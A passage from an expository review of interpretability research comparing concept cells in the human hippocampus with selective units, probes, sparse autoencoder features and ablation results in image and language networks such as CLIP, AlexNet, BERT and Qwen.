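The weakness of this argument is that it assumes random stimuli. Photographs of two blonde actresses have much in common, and the signals that reach the hippocampus presumably do too. Unless earlier stages make these signals much less alike, step 3 fails for the pairs that matter most. The neurons in the model also learn independently, so a large group may end up responding to the same stimulus. Calvo Tapia and colleagues suggest that inhibition between neurons would spread them more evenly across stimuli.

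The near-right angles that make superposition possible also produce selective units here. A layer can store many features in overlapping directions, and a neuron in the next layer whose weights point along one of those directions will respond to that feature alone. Collins and Jin proposed this arrangement, in which selective neurons take their input from a distributed code. Finding selective cells in the hippocampus therefore does not show how the areas that provide its input represent the same people.

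The four reasons apply differently to brains, to the hidden layers of a *transformer*, and to its *residual stream*. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and researchers look for features in both places. The hidden layers contain units with a nonlinear function, like those in other networks. The residual stream runs between these layers. It is a list of numbers for each word or part of a word, and every layer adds its output to it.

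| Reason | Brain | Hidden-layer units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity cannot be negative | Yes, though a cell with high background activity can signal by firing less | Yes with ReLU, but not with every function | No |
| Activity costs energy | Yes | Only if training penalises total activity | No, in ordinary training |
| Each unit has its own threshold | Yes | Yes, or another function applied to each unit | No |
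| Units with many inputs learn to follow one stimulus | Possibly, if the inputs are different enough | They have many inputs, but training changes the weights to reduce the whole network's error | No, because its coordinates only add up what the layers write |

There is some evidence that brains dedicate cells to single features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) points out that cells in the early visual cortex and face-selective cells have strikingly similar tuning in different individuals, and even in different species. If each brain packed its features into its own random mixture of cells, we would expect the tuning of single cells to differ between brains. The similarity suggests that some prominent features reliably get dedicated neurons, although shared anatomy or similar visual experience might also explain it. The same test would be hard to run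 on concept cells, because the people and places they respond to depend on the patient's life.

At least one of the four reasons for units to line up with features applies to hidden layers, and sometimes two do. None applies to the residual stream, so researchers who study it look for features in directions instead of single coordinates.

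## Selective units in artificial networks

Researchers have also looked for concept cells in artificial networks, where they can test every unit on as many inputs as they like. In 2021 one group found units that closely resemble the cells in the 2005 recordings.

### Units for Spider-Man and Donald Trump

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and they examined the last convolutional layer of the image network. To find out what a unit responds to, they collected the real pictures that activated it most, generated artificial pictures by repeatedly adjusting an image to raise the unit's activity (*feature visualization*), and showed the network images of written English words.

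They set one of these units beside the Halle Berry cell and beside a unit from an older image network:

| | Halle Berry cell | CLIP unit 244 | Unit 483 in an older network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Berry, also in costume | Spider-Man in costume, and spiders | Faces of people in general |
| Drawings | Berry | Spider-Man, and spider icons | No significant response to drawn faces |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and others | No significant response |

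The CLIP unit is invariant like the human cell, since a spider, a man in a red costume and the letters of a word share no simple visual property. But it is less selective, because it responds to ordinary spiders, while the Berry cell did not respond to other women in the Catwoman costume. Part of the difference may come from the tests, because a patient sees about a hundred pictures, and nobody tested the Berry cell with the equivalent of a spider.

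Goh and colleagues looked at the inputs that each of 50 randomly sampled units responded to most. By their own judgement, 76% of the units were interpretable and 18% were polysemantic, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%. With so few units, the true share of interpretable ones could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no unit of their own and are represented by a combination of units. There is no Jennifer Aniston unit, for example, but a unit for the series *Friends* responds to her. Combinations of units also represent emotions. The image features that match the phrase "I feel jealous" are mainly those for success and grumpiness. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the work, adds that CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco. The researchers found no unit for the city and no obvious combination such as "California" and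 "city", and they suspect that the information lies in a direction across many units.

Donald Trump was the only person with a unit in every version of CLIP that Goh and colleagues studied. To examine this unit, they sorted pictures by how strongly they activated it, took a fixed number from each level, and labelled about 650 of them without knowing the level. At activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the pictures related to Trump. The unit also responded, more weakly, to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Goh and colleagues compare the unit to a landscape of associations in which Trump is the highest peak.

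Some units responded to things with no meaningful connection. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and people called Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The first unit may have begun by responding to similar spellings and then come to respond to whatever those words refer to. Goh and colleagues could not rule out coincidence, because among so many possible pairs some will look connected by chance.

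Invariance also has a drawback, because a unit that responds alike to a thing and to its name cannot, by itself, indicate which of the two is in the picture. When the researchers wrote "trash" eight times across photographs of other things, CLIP classified 95% of them as waste containers. The human cells that Rey and colleagues recorded carry a little more information about which was presented, since they often responded to a name and to a picture with different timing.

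### Whether CLIP predicts activity in the hippocampus

If CLIP's units resemble concept cells, CLIP might also predict activity in the hippocampus better than a network trained only on pictures. Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, using functional MRI scans of five people who had each seen 50 pictures 35 times. Functional MRI measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue (voxels) that each contain many thousands of neurons.

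They measured the distance between the patterns of activity for each of the 1,225 possible pairs of pictures, once in a brain region and once in a network, and then calculated how well the two sets of distances correlated. Franch and colleagues later made a similar comparison with words.

CLIP did not predict the hippocampus significantly better than ResNet-50, the comparable network trained only on pictures. When Choksi and colleagues pooled their models into groups, four image networks trained on pictures together with text or sound predicted it significantly better as a group than eight picture-only networks and three language models. The four reached the *noise ceiling*, which is the average correlation between one person's list of differences and another's.

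That standard may be easy to meet, because people's hippocampal patterns hardly agreed. Across the whole hippocampus, the correlation between people was 0.012, indistinguishable from zero. It rose reliably above chance only when the researchers kept only the 30 or so voxels that responded most strongly. The multimodal group also did better in the fusiform region, a part of the visual cortex, so its advantage is not specific to the area where concept cells are common. Even a clear result would concern the whole pattern of activity rather than single units. Two systems can group pictures the same way even if one has a unit for each concept and the other has no such units, as Yan's rotated codes for English and Spanish show.

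### Why measures of selectivity disagree

Goh and colleagues warn in the appendix to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that their plots show how often a strongly active unit has found its subject, but not how often it misses it. Researchers have several ways of measuring selectivity, and they answer different questions:

- **Top-activating examples** are the inputs that make a unit respond most strongly. Researchers look for what they have in common.
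- **Precision** is the share of inputs above some threshold that belong to the class in question.
- **Recall** is the share of the class that lies above the threshold.
- **The area under the ROC curve**, which served as the test for the 2005 recordings, is the chance that a random member of the class activates the unit more than a random non-member, counting ties as half.
- **Class-conditional selectivity** compares the unit's mean activity for the class, μ₁, with its mean activity for everything else, μ₂. It is (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂).
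- **Informedness** is recall minus the share of non-members above the threshold, at the threshold where this difference is largest.

Suppose a class makes up one in 1,000 inputs, and a unit fires to 95% of the class and 1% of everything else. Among a million inputs, it fires to 950 of the 1,000 members and 9,990 of the 999,000 non-members. The other measures also depend on how strongly it fires, so suppose its responses are spread evenly between 0 and 10 when it fires to the class, and between 0 and 8 when it fires to anything else.

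| Measure | Value for this unit |
|---|---|
| Share of the 60 strongest responses that belong to the class | 100% |
| Class-conditional selectivity | 0.98 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.97 |
| Recall, counting any firing | 95% |
| Informedness | 0.94 |
| Recall at the lowest threshold that lets in no errors | 19% |
| Precision, counting any firing | 9% |

Only 950 of the 10,940 inputs that make the unit fire belong to the class, although it looks like a nearly perfect detector if one examines only its 60 strongest responses. Raising the threshold to 7.8 would make about half of the remaining responses correct, but the unit would then miss 79% of the class.

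All the values are correct. They differ because precision depends on the base rate, which is how common the class is among the inputs. If the researchers had tested the unit on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, its precision would have been 99%, while its recall, ROC area and class-conditional selectivity would have stayed the same. A test with a handful of categories is therefore weak evidence of how reliable a unit is when its subject is rare, as nearly every subject is in ordinary life. The same applies to brain recordings, where a cell with this unit's 1% false-positive rate would have a 45% chance of responding to none of the 80 pictures that did not show Aniston alone.

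A unit with low precision can still be useful. When this unit fires, the odds that the class is present rise from 1:999 to 95:999. If a second, equally selective unit makes its errors independently of the first, the odds when both fire are about 9:1, and with a third such unit they are over 800:1. A layer can therefore identify something reliably by combining several units that are unreliable individually. This is a distributed code, even though each unit would look like a grandmother cell if judged only by the examples that activate it most.

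### The search for object detectors

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, reported that a network trained only to classify scenes, such as bedrooms, develops units that detect objects in those scenes. They took the 60 pictures that activated a unit most and asked people what those pictures had in common. A unit counted as an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 pictures fitted one label.

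Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to the same units in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. Jeffrey Bowers, who had defended grandmother cells in 2009, was part of the group. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the 721,536 training photographs that it classified correctly. The photographs fall into 1,000 classes, so each class is about as rare as the one in the example above.

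None of the examined units responded more strongly to every member of one class than to any other picture. How close they came depends on the measure. In one layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units had a class-conditional selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 pictures. Class-conditional selectivity is often this high because most units are silent for most pictures. A unit that responds equally strongly to 10% of a class and to 0.5% of all other pictures scores 0.90, although it does not respond to 90% of the class.

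Their main example is a unit that seems to detect monarch butterflies. Of its 60 strongest responses, 59 were to monarchs, but those are only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the collection, and the unit did not respond at all to 72 others. Its informedness peaks at 0.82, at a threshold where about 99% of the pictures above it showed something else. Across the whole network, no threshold on any unit captured more than 8% of a class without also including other pictures.

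Gale and colleagues conclude that such units are not object detectors. The 99% figure makes the unit look worse than it is, because only one in 581 of the pictures shows a monarch. An informedness of 0.82 means that at most 18% of the other pictures were above the threshold, so the unit separates monarchs from the rest fairly well. The 8% comes from a severe test, since a single odd picture can spoil the result and a larger collection contains more odd pictures. The 72 monarchs that produced no response are better evidence for the conclusion, because that count does not depend on the number of other pictures.

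The class labels may also be the wrong concepts. Gale and colleagues suggest that the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other things. If that feature were a pattern of orange and black, the unit might detect the pattern very well but the butterfly poorly. Researchers could find out only by labelling the pictures for the pattern. A low selectivity score can always mean that the researcher has not yet thought of the right description.

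The group also tested feature visualization by showing volunteers panels of 100 generated pictures per unit and asking whether the pictures had an object in common. The volunteers said yes 71% of the time for output units, which training assigns to classes, and when they agreed on an object, it nearly always matched the class. For hidden units, they said yes 21% or 22% of the time, and fewer than 5% of the units had pictures in which at least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object. When they did agree, the object matched the class of the unit's most activating photograph only about a quarter to a third of the time, although the generated pictures and the photograph should reveal the same preference.

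### Where a test can include every input

Even 721,536 photographs are only a sample, and an untested picture might have activated the unit. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, avoided this problem by training small networks on a task with a limited set of inputs. Each input was a string of 500 ones and zeros. The standard version had 500 strings in ten classes. All members of a class had the same block of ones in the same place, and their other digits were random. The researchers counted a hidden unit as selective only if its activity for every member of a class was separate from its activity for every other string.

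Usually, up to 10% of the hidden units met this standard. Selective units appeared even though the networks received one string at a time, so they do not arise only from holding several things at once, which Bowers's group had proposed as a reason for them. The shared block of ones seems to have mattered more. When the researchers randomly switched off some of the ones in each string's block, the number of selective units fell, and it reached zero when about 40% were off.

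Very few selective units appeared in the hidden layer when the target output was localist, with one unit per class. When training used *dropout*, randomly switching off 90% of the hidden units at each step, the average number of selective units rose from 18 to 74. With only ten classes, some must have had several selective units each. Gale, Martin and Bowers think these copies protect against this kind of noise. A distributed pattern loses some of its units at almost every step, while a selective unit is either intact or missing, and if it is missing a copy can replace it. At 20% dropout the number was slightly lower than without dropout, so the increase appears only when the noise is severe.

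These results apply to simple inputs that the researchers designed to contain a shortcut. But they show that a network can have units that are perfectly selective over every input it will ever receive, which nobody can show for a brain or a large network.

### One unit with a different meaning in each dataset

Language is harder to sample than images from 1,000 classes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied units in the final layer of Google's language model BERT. They gave the model four collections of text totaling 624,712 sentences, then read the ten sentences from each collection that activated each unit most.

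Unit 221 showed different patterns in different collections of text. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked what particular songs mean. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described people pulling out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie. Any one collection would have supported a confident label for the unit. The units examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

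Two annotators judged whether each set of ten sentences shared a pattern, without knowing whether the set came from a unit, from a random direction or from random sentences:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Sentences chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

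The sentences that score highest along a random direction therefore seem to share a meaning as clearly as those that most activate a single unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together and each dataset in its own region. The sentences farthest along any direction within one region are close to one another, so they are similar. In another region, the same direction leads to a different group of similar sentences.

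Some meanings did carry over between the novels and the Wikipedia passages. For about a quarter of unit-word pairs, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer as the unit's activity rose within one collection. About 6% of pairs showed the same trend in both collections, roughly twice as many as we would expect if the two were unrelated.

The equal scores for units and random directions are less surprising because the units came from the output of BERT's final layer. That output is part of the residual stream, where nothing treats a single coordinate specially. Goh and colleagues studied a layer where a function acts on each unit separately, and had the impression that units were easier to interpret than random directions. They did not measure this, but it fits the argument about privileged bases.

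*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that next-token neurons, which raise the probability of one particular next word or part of a word, may escape the illusion. Researchers can label these neurons by their effect on the output, so the label does not depend on which texts the researchers read. The study also drew its examples from a mixture of text collections, and the strongest examples for each unit came from at least two of them. However, it examined only strong activity, so a next-token neuron could still have other roles at lower levels. Goh and colleagues found a similar difference in CLIP, where a unit for East Africa responded most strongly to flags and country names but, at the much more common middle levels of activity, responded mostly to people's ethnicity.

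### How many units a concept needs

Researchers can start from a concept and look for the units that reveal it, rather than start from a unit and look for what it responds to. A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to predict from a network's activity whether the input has some property. A *sparse* probe is limited to a few units, and the researcher varies how many.

If one unit predicts a property as well as a hundred do, the network may have a dedicated unit for it. Suppose unit 1 fires to concepts A and B, and unit 2 fires to concepts A and C. Each concept occurs in 1% of texts, independently of the others. When unit 1 fires, A is present only about half the time, but when both units fire, A is present 99% of the time. A large improvement in prediction from one unit to two therefore suggests that the units are polysemantic and the code is distributed.

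Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied sparse probes to language models. They catalogued many polysemantic units and examined whether *context neurons*, which respond to a kind of text as a whole, each had a single meaning. Goh and colleagues had done something similar with CLIP, using a classifier limited to an average of three units per class. The correct class, out of 1,000, was among its top five guesses 56% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. Much of the information about a class, though far from all of it, is thus concentrated in a few units.

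A probe shows that someone could read the concept from those units, but not that the network does so, just as a decoder applied to a monkey's neurons does not show what the monkey used. Probes also learn from labelled examples, so the base-rate problem applies to them too. A probe trained on equal numbers of French and English sentences may perform badly on a collection in which one sentence in 1,000 is French.

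### Language models and tables in 2026

AlexNet and BERT are old and small by today's standards, but more recent work still finds very few units with one meaning. In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) mapped the 1.1 million hidden-layer units of Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, to find units that respond to abstract patterns, such as a tipping point, independently of the text's subject and language. Each pattern involved 40,000 to 53,000 units, about 4% of the total, and very few units were specific to one pattern or subject. At most 27 concepts could have separate sets of that size, so the sets must overlap heavily if the model represents more concepts than that.

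He also mapped 30 models from 11 families. In all of them, units for languages were strongest in the first and last layers, and units for subjects and abstract patterns lay in between. In one family, which also processes images and sound, this arrangement occupied only the first layers. This would mean that language models divide labour in an orderly way between large groups of units and use a distributed code within each group. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from a preprint by a single author who does not explain how he made the maps, so others cannot judge whether a different way of assigning units would produce the same groups.

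Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for selective units in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records of emergency patients and treated groups of diagnoses as concepts. For each diagnosis, they ranked all 2,304 units by how much information their activity gave about it. They then calculated two scores for each pair of a unit and a diagnosis:

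surprisal = −ln(rank / 2,304)

selectivity = surprisal for this diagnosis / sum of the surprisals for all diagnoses

The most selective unit, with a selectivity of 0.73, had a surprisal of 6.13 for congenital malformations, which means it ranked fifth. Its surprisals for all the other diagnoses added up to only about 2.3, while a random unit would average about 1 for each, so it ranked near the bottom for nearly all of them. In two of four prediction tasks, the best unit was more selective than chance would explain. Knauer and Rodner conclude that some units are moderately selective but none is a grandmother cell.

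Even the moderate selectivity is hard to interpret, because both scores depend on ranks. For every diagnosis, some unit ranks first and receives the maximum surprisal, however little information it carries. A unit could rank fifth for a rare diagnosis because even the best units are poor. Selectivity also tends to be higher when researchers test fewer diagnoses, as Knauer and Rodner note, because it is divided by a sum with fewer terms. They report that their search found better units than two kinds of sparse probe, but they compared them on the scores the search was designed to maximise. Precision and recall for the best unit would better show whether a doctor could interpret it.

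### From units to learned directions

If most features are directions across many units, researchers need a way of finding the directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to do this from the activity of the first. It takes the activity *h* of a layer and produces a much longer list *f*, most of whose entries are zero, from which it tries to rebuild the original:

f = ReLU(Eh + c)

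h′ = Df + d

E and D are matrices of weights, and c and d are lists of constants. Training reduces the sum of the error between h and h′ and a penalty on the total of *f*. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest entries of *f*. Each column of D is a direction in the original layer, and the matching entry of *f* is a new unit that measures how much of that direction is present. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, many rare features shared a few dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover such features without being given them in advance.

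The new units belong to the autoencoder, not to the model that researchers want to understand. If one of them responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge, the autoencoder has a localist code for the bridge, but the model may represent it with a pattern over thousands of units. Collins and Jin proposed a similar arrangement for the brain, except that here researchers added the selective units. Nordfors lists the Golden Gate Bridge, immunology, errors in computer code and sycophancy (flattering the user) among the concepts for which earlier work had found units or learned features.

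An autoencoder removes one objection to looking for concepts in the residual stream, because it supplies coordinates trained to be sparse. But researchers still have to decide what each new unit means, with the same difficulties as before.

**Labels from top examples.** A feature that is active on one word in 1,000 is active 10,000 times in ten million words, so a researcher who reads the 20 strongest cases sees 0.2% of them. Precision can be perfect among those 20 and 9% across all 10,000, as in the example of the rare class. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that their illusion affects directions as much as units, so a convincing list of examples needs to be compared with lists from random directions.

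An autoencoder can learn only from the activity that its training text produces in the model. If that text never mentions Aniston, nothing in training would lead the autoencoder to form a unit for her, just as a screening session cannot find cells for people who are not in the pictures. The lack of such a unit would not show that the model has no representation of her.

**The number of features.** The researcher chooses the length of *f*, the autoencoder's list of features, before training. With a longer list, the autoencoder can split a feature for dogs into features for breeds, and each may look like a clean concept. The length therefore does not show how many concepts the model has, and what counts as one concept depends partly on the researcher's choice.

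The penalty on activity can create misleading units. Suppose the model represents "animal" as the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the animal is a dog, so a dog produces (1, 1). An autoencoder with one unit for each direction rebuilds a dog exactly, with a total activity of 2. If it instead gives dogs their own unit in the direction (0.71, 0.71), it needs an activity of only 1.41 and rebuilds everything just as well. Training therefore favours the second solution, in which the "animal" unit responds to cats and horses but never to dogs. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. The unit's top examples would all be animals and its precision would be perfect, so only a test of recall would reveal that it misses dogs.

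Knauer and Rodner point out that sparse autoencoders also take a lot of computing time, so they searched the original units first. A researcher can use both approaches by comparing the best single unit, the best few units and the best learned feature for the same concept, using the same mixture of inputs and reporting both precision and recall. If a single unit does as well as the learned feature, the model has a unit that can be interpreted on its own. If the learned feature does much better, the concept is present in the layer but distributed across its units.

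## What happens when single units are silenced or activated

A probe shows what someone could read from a unit's activity. To find out whether the rest of the network or brain uses that activity, researchers have to change it and see what else changes. They can silence a unit that would normally be active (*ablation*, which includes fixing its activity at a constant value) or activate one that would normally be silent.

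### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A unit is *necessary* for a concept if silencing it stops the system from recognising or using the concept. It is *sufficient* if activating it makes the system behave as if the concept were present. The effect of silencing or activating a unit is *specific* if the system's other concepts and abilities stay the same. Testing each of these claims needs a separate comparison.

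| Claim | What researchers do | What they should compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Silence the unit | Silencing other units that are about as active |
| Sufficiency | Activate the unit when the concept is absent | The same input without the activation, and with a different unit activated equally strongly |
| Specificity | Either of these | The effect on related concepts, on unrelated concepts, and on general abilities such as writing fluently |

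The imaginary six-unit codes for Jennifer Aniston, Halle Berry, the Sydney Opera House and the Tower of Pisa show how such tests can mislead. In the localist code, units 1 and 2 both represent only Aniston. Silencing unit 1 has no effect because unit 2 still signals her, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that unit 1 has nothing to do with Aniston. In the sparse code, units 1 and 2 represent Aniston, and units 2 and 3 represent Berry. If recognition requires both of a concept's units, silencing unit 2 prevents recognition of both women but does not affect recognition of the buildings. An experimenter who tested only Aniston and the Opera House would wrongly conclude that unit 2 was specific to Aniston.

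### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. They then trained a simple classifier to judge reviews from the network's final state and found that one unit tracked sentiment on its own. A threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. They concluded that the network stored almost all its information about sentiment in that one unit.

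They also tested whether setting the unit's value was enough to control the tone of the text the network wrote. With the unit held at 1, the network praised trousers and hammocks. With it held at −1, the network complained about broken products, though some of these negative reviews still contained praise. The evidence consists of sample reviews, which show that the unit influences tone but not how reliably. A stronger test would count favourable reviews at each setting and repeat this with other units.

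In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) trained new classifiers with and without the unit. The table shows the percentage of reviews each classifier labeled correctly.

| Reviews | All units | All except the sentiment unit | Sentiment unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (sentences from film reviews) | 91.8 | 91.9 | 88.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 87.5 | 87.0 | 84.5 |
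| Amazon customer reviews | 91.4 | 90.7 | 88.3 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 92.3 | 91.8 | 91.5 |

Removing the sentiment unit made almost no difference. The unit alone did best on the IMDB reviews, which Radford and colleagues had used for their comparison. It made 11% more errors than the full set of units there, and 39% more on the Stanford sentences. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained classifiers on 1,000 random groups of 100 units, and most did better on the Stanford sentences than the sentiment unit alone. Each group had only a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment unit, so other units must also carry plenty of information about sentiment.

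However, they removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs. The network had read each review with the unit working normally, and other units may have picked up sentiment from that unit. The results show that a classifier can do without the unit, but not that the network can. Thomas and French's analysis of monkey neurons had the same limitation.

The label "sentiment" also needs qualifying, because the network's final state seems to depend heavily on the last words it has read. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford sentence, the accuracy of the classifier using all units fell from 92% to 52%. This fits Radford and colleagues' observation that the unit gives a running estimate of the sentiment of the nearby text, which can differ from the reviewer's overall verdict.

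Research on later language models has moved from single units to directions in activation space. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that, in a range of models, one direction captures most of the sentiment information, and that changing activity along it affects the models' behavior in toy tasks and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

### Selectivity and damage in image networks

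If the most selective units matter most to a network, silencing them should impair it most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* by silencing units one at a time in three image-classification networks and measuring how selective each unit was for its preferred class.

In a network trained to read handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from silencing it was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted damage. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so silencing more selective units tended to do less damage. Morcos and colleagues concluded that networks may not need highly selective units to perform well. They also found that silencing units harmed networks that had memorised random labels more than networks that had learned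 real patterns. Among 192 networks with different training settings, those that withstood silencing better also classified new pictures more accurately, with a correlation of 0.914.

The damage from silencing a unit depends partly on the value it is fixed at. Morcos and colleagues fixed units at zero, after finding that fixing them at their average activity hurt the networks more. A unit may seldom take its average value, so fixing it there can distort the next layer's input on nearly every example. Zero is safer for a unit that is usually inactive, but not for one that is always active.

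Bolei Zhou, who had led the earlier search for object detectors, objected to using overall accuracy to measure the damage from silencing a unit. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues silenced a unit that responds to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

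Overall accuracy could hardly have shown this. If silencing a unit destroyed performance on one class and left the other 364 unchanged, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.27 percentage points. A broadly tuned unit can easily look more important if silencing it slightly harms every class. Averaging over classes explains less of the CIFAR-10 result, because that dataset has only ten classes and losing one could lower overall accuracy by up to ten points.

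For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the same network, silencing that unit alone reduced accuracy by more than ten points for at least one class. Some of these drops could be due to chance, because each is the largest across 365 classes and each class had only 200 test pictures. If silencing a unit changed 5% of the answers in each class at random, as often for the better as for the worse, the worst-hit class would typically lose about five points. But chance would not explain which classes were affected. Silencing a unit that responds to waterfalls reduced accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points, and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs.

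Zhou and colleagues confirmed that silencing selective units does less damage to overall accuracy, and found that it does more damage to the class each unit affects most. So selectivity is evidence of a narrow role, which a unit usually shares with others. When the researchers silenced the five most important units for a class together, its accuracy fell by 28 points on average, and with ten units it fell by more than 40. Silencing the same number of random units made almost no difference. Each class therefore depends heavily on a small group of units, rather than on a single unit or equally on the whole layer.

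*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar mixture: some units mattered to most classes, some to particular classes, and some to none. Silencing a unit in the last group might have no effect because another unit duplicates it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, give this as a reason to distrust experiments that silence one unit at a time.

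They also point out that silencing units in a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units. To test that, they added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes made them worse.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) complicates this conclusion by showing that selectivity matters during the first passes through the training data. A network might therefore use selective units to learn and later stop needing them. Ablation after training would not reveal this role. The paper's review of earlier work also reports that increasing selectivity made networks harder to fool with images designed to mislead them, while reducing it helped them handle natural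 distortions. Whether selective units help can therefore depend on the kind of test.

### Knowledge neurons

Language models invite a more ambitious test, because researchers can ask them for facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the hidden-layer units in BERT that express particular facts, such as that the capital of Ireland is Dublin. They gave the model sentences with the answer missing and scored every unit as follows:

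score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here *a* is the unit's normal activity, P(x) is the probability the model gives to the right answer when the unit's activity is x, and P′ is the slope of P. The formula adds up the changes in probability as the unit goes from silent to its normal activity. Because nothing else varies, the sum equals P(a) − P(0), which is how much silencing the unit lowers the probability. The researchers approximated the sum in 20 steps.

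They kept the units that scored highly for most of the different phrasings of a fact, about four per fact out of nearly 37,000. They then tested these units on 27,738 facts:

- Silencing a fact's units reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average. Silencing units chosen for being highly active reduced it by 1.5%.
- Doubling the activity of a fact's units raised the probability by 31%. Doubling the highly active units lowered it by 1.3%.
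- In texts from a web search, the units were active on average when the text named both parts of the fact (0.485), but barely when it named only the first (0.019).

The silencing result is weaker than it looks. Dai and colleagues selected the units because silencing them lowers the probability of the right answer, so some fall was guaranteed for the phrasings used in the selection. The selection did not guarantee the effect of doubling or the response to web texts. The small number of units per fact is not a finding either, because the researchers adjusted their threshold until the average was between two and five. The results do show that so few units can change the probability by almost a third.

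Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 units on average, or about 30% of each fact's units, while two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared 0.09. Silencing the units for Ireland's capital may therefore affect other capitals too, just as silencing unit 2 in the sparse code affected both actresses.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that these units do not store knowledge. They applied the method to grammar, using sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". It picked out one unit shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". They reason that if the same method finds units for both facts and plural words, it is finding patterns in which words the model tends to produce. A defender could reply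 that grammatical features can have their own units, just as facts can. The result removes a reason for thinking that the units for facts have a special role in knowledge, though it does not show that they are unimportant.

Their other finding weakens the original claim more. Changing the units shifted the probabilities but had only a limited effect on which answer the model gave. For example, a 29% fall takes a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, which may still be the highest of any answer. In that case, the model would be less sure of the fact but would not have forgotten it.

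Niu and colleagues also propose stricter tests of whether an intervention has changed a fact. If a researcher edits a model so that it calls Rome the capital of Canada, it should also answer "Rome" when asked for Canada's capital. If it lists toothache as something dentists treat, it should also list tooth pain. ROME, a well-known method for editing a model's weights, failed both kinds of test. These tests resemble the one for invariance in the hippocampus.

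Silencing units that have no effect would leave all knowledge intact, so a good specificity score means little unless silencing also suppresses the target knowledge. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) measured both how much silencing a set of units suppresses the target knowledge and how well other knowledge survives. The method that preserved other knowledge best was weaker at suppressing the target.

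### Entity cells

Facts about Barack Obama include his wife, his party and his birthplace. If a language model had a grandmother cell for Obama, silencing it should impair all of these facts at once. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for such units, which they call *entity cells*, using 200 well-known people, places and other things. They tested seven models and found the clearest results in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. They searched for the cells in four steps:

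1. They gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every hidden-layer unit at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the name.
2. They expressed each unit's activity as *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below its average for 399 general prompts.
3. They gave each unit a stability score, S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + 0.000001), where both are taken over the prompts about one entity.
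4. They chose the unit with the highest score as the candidate for that entity.

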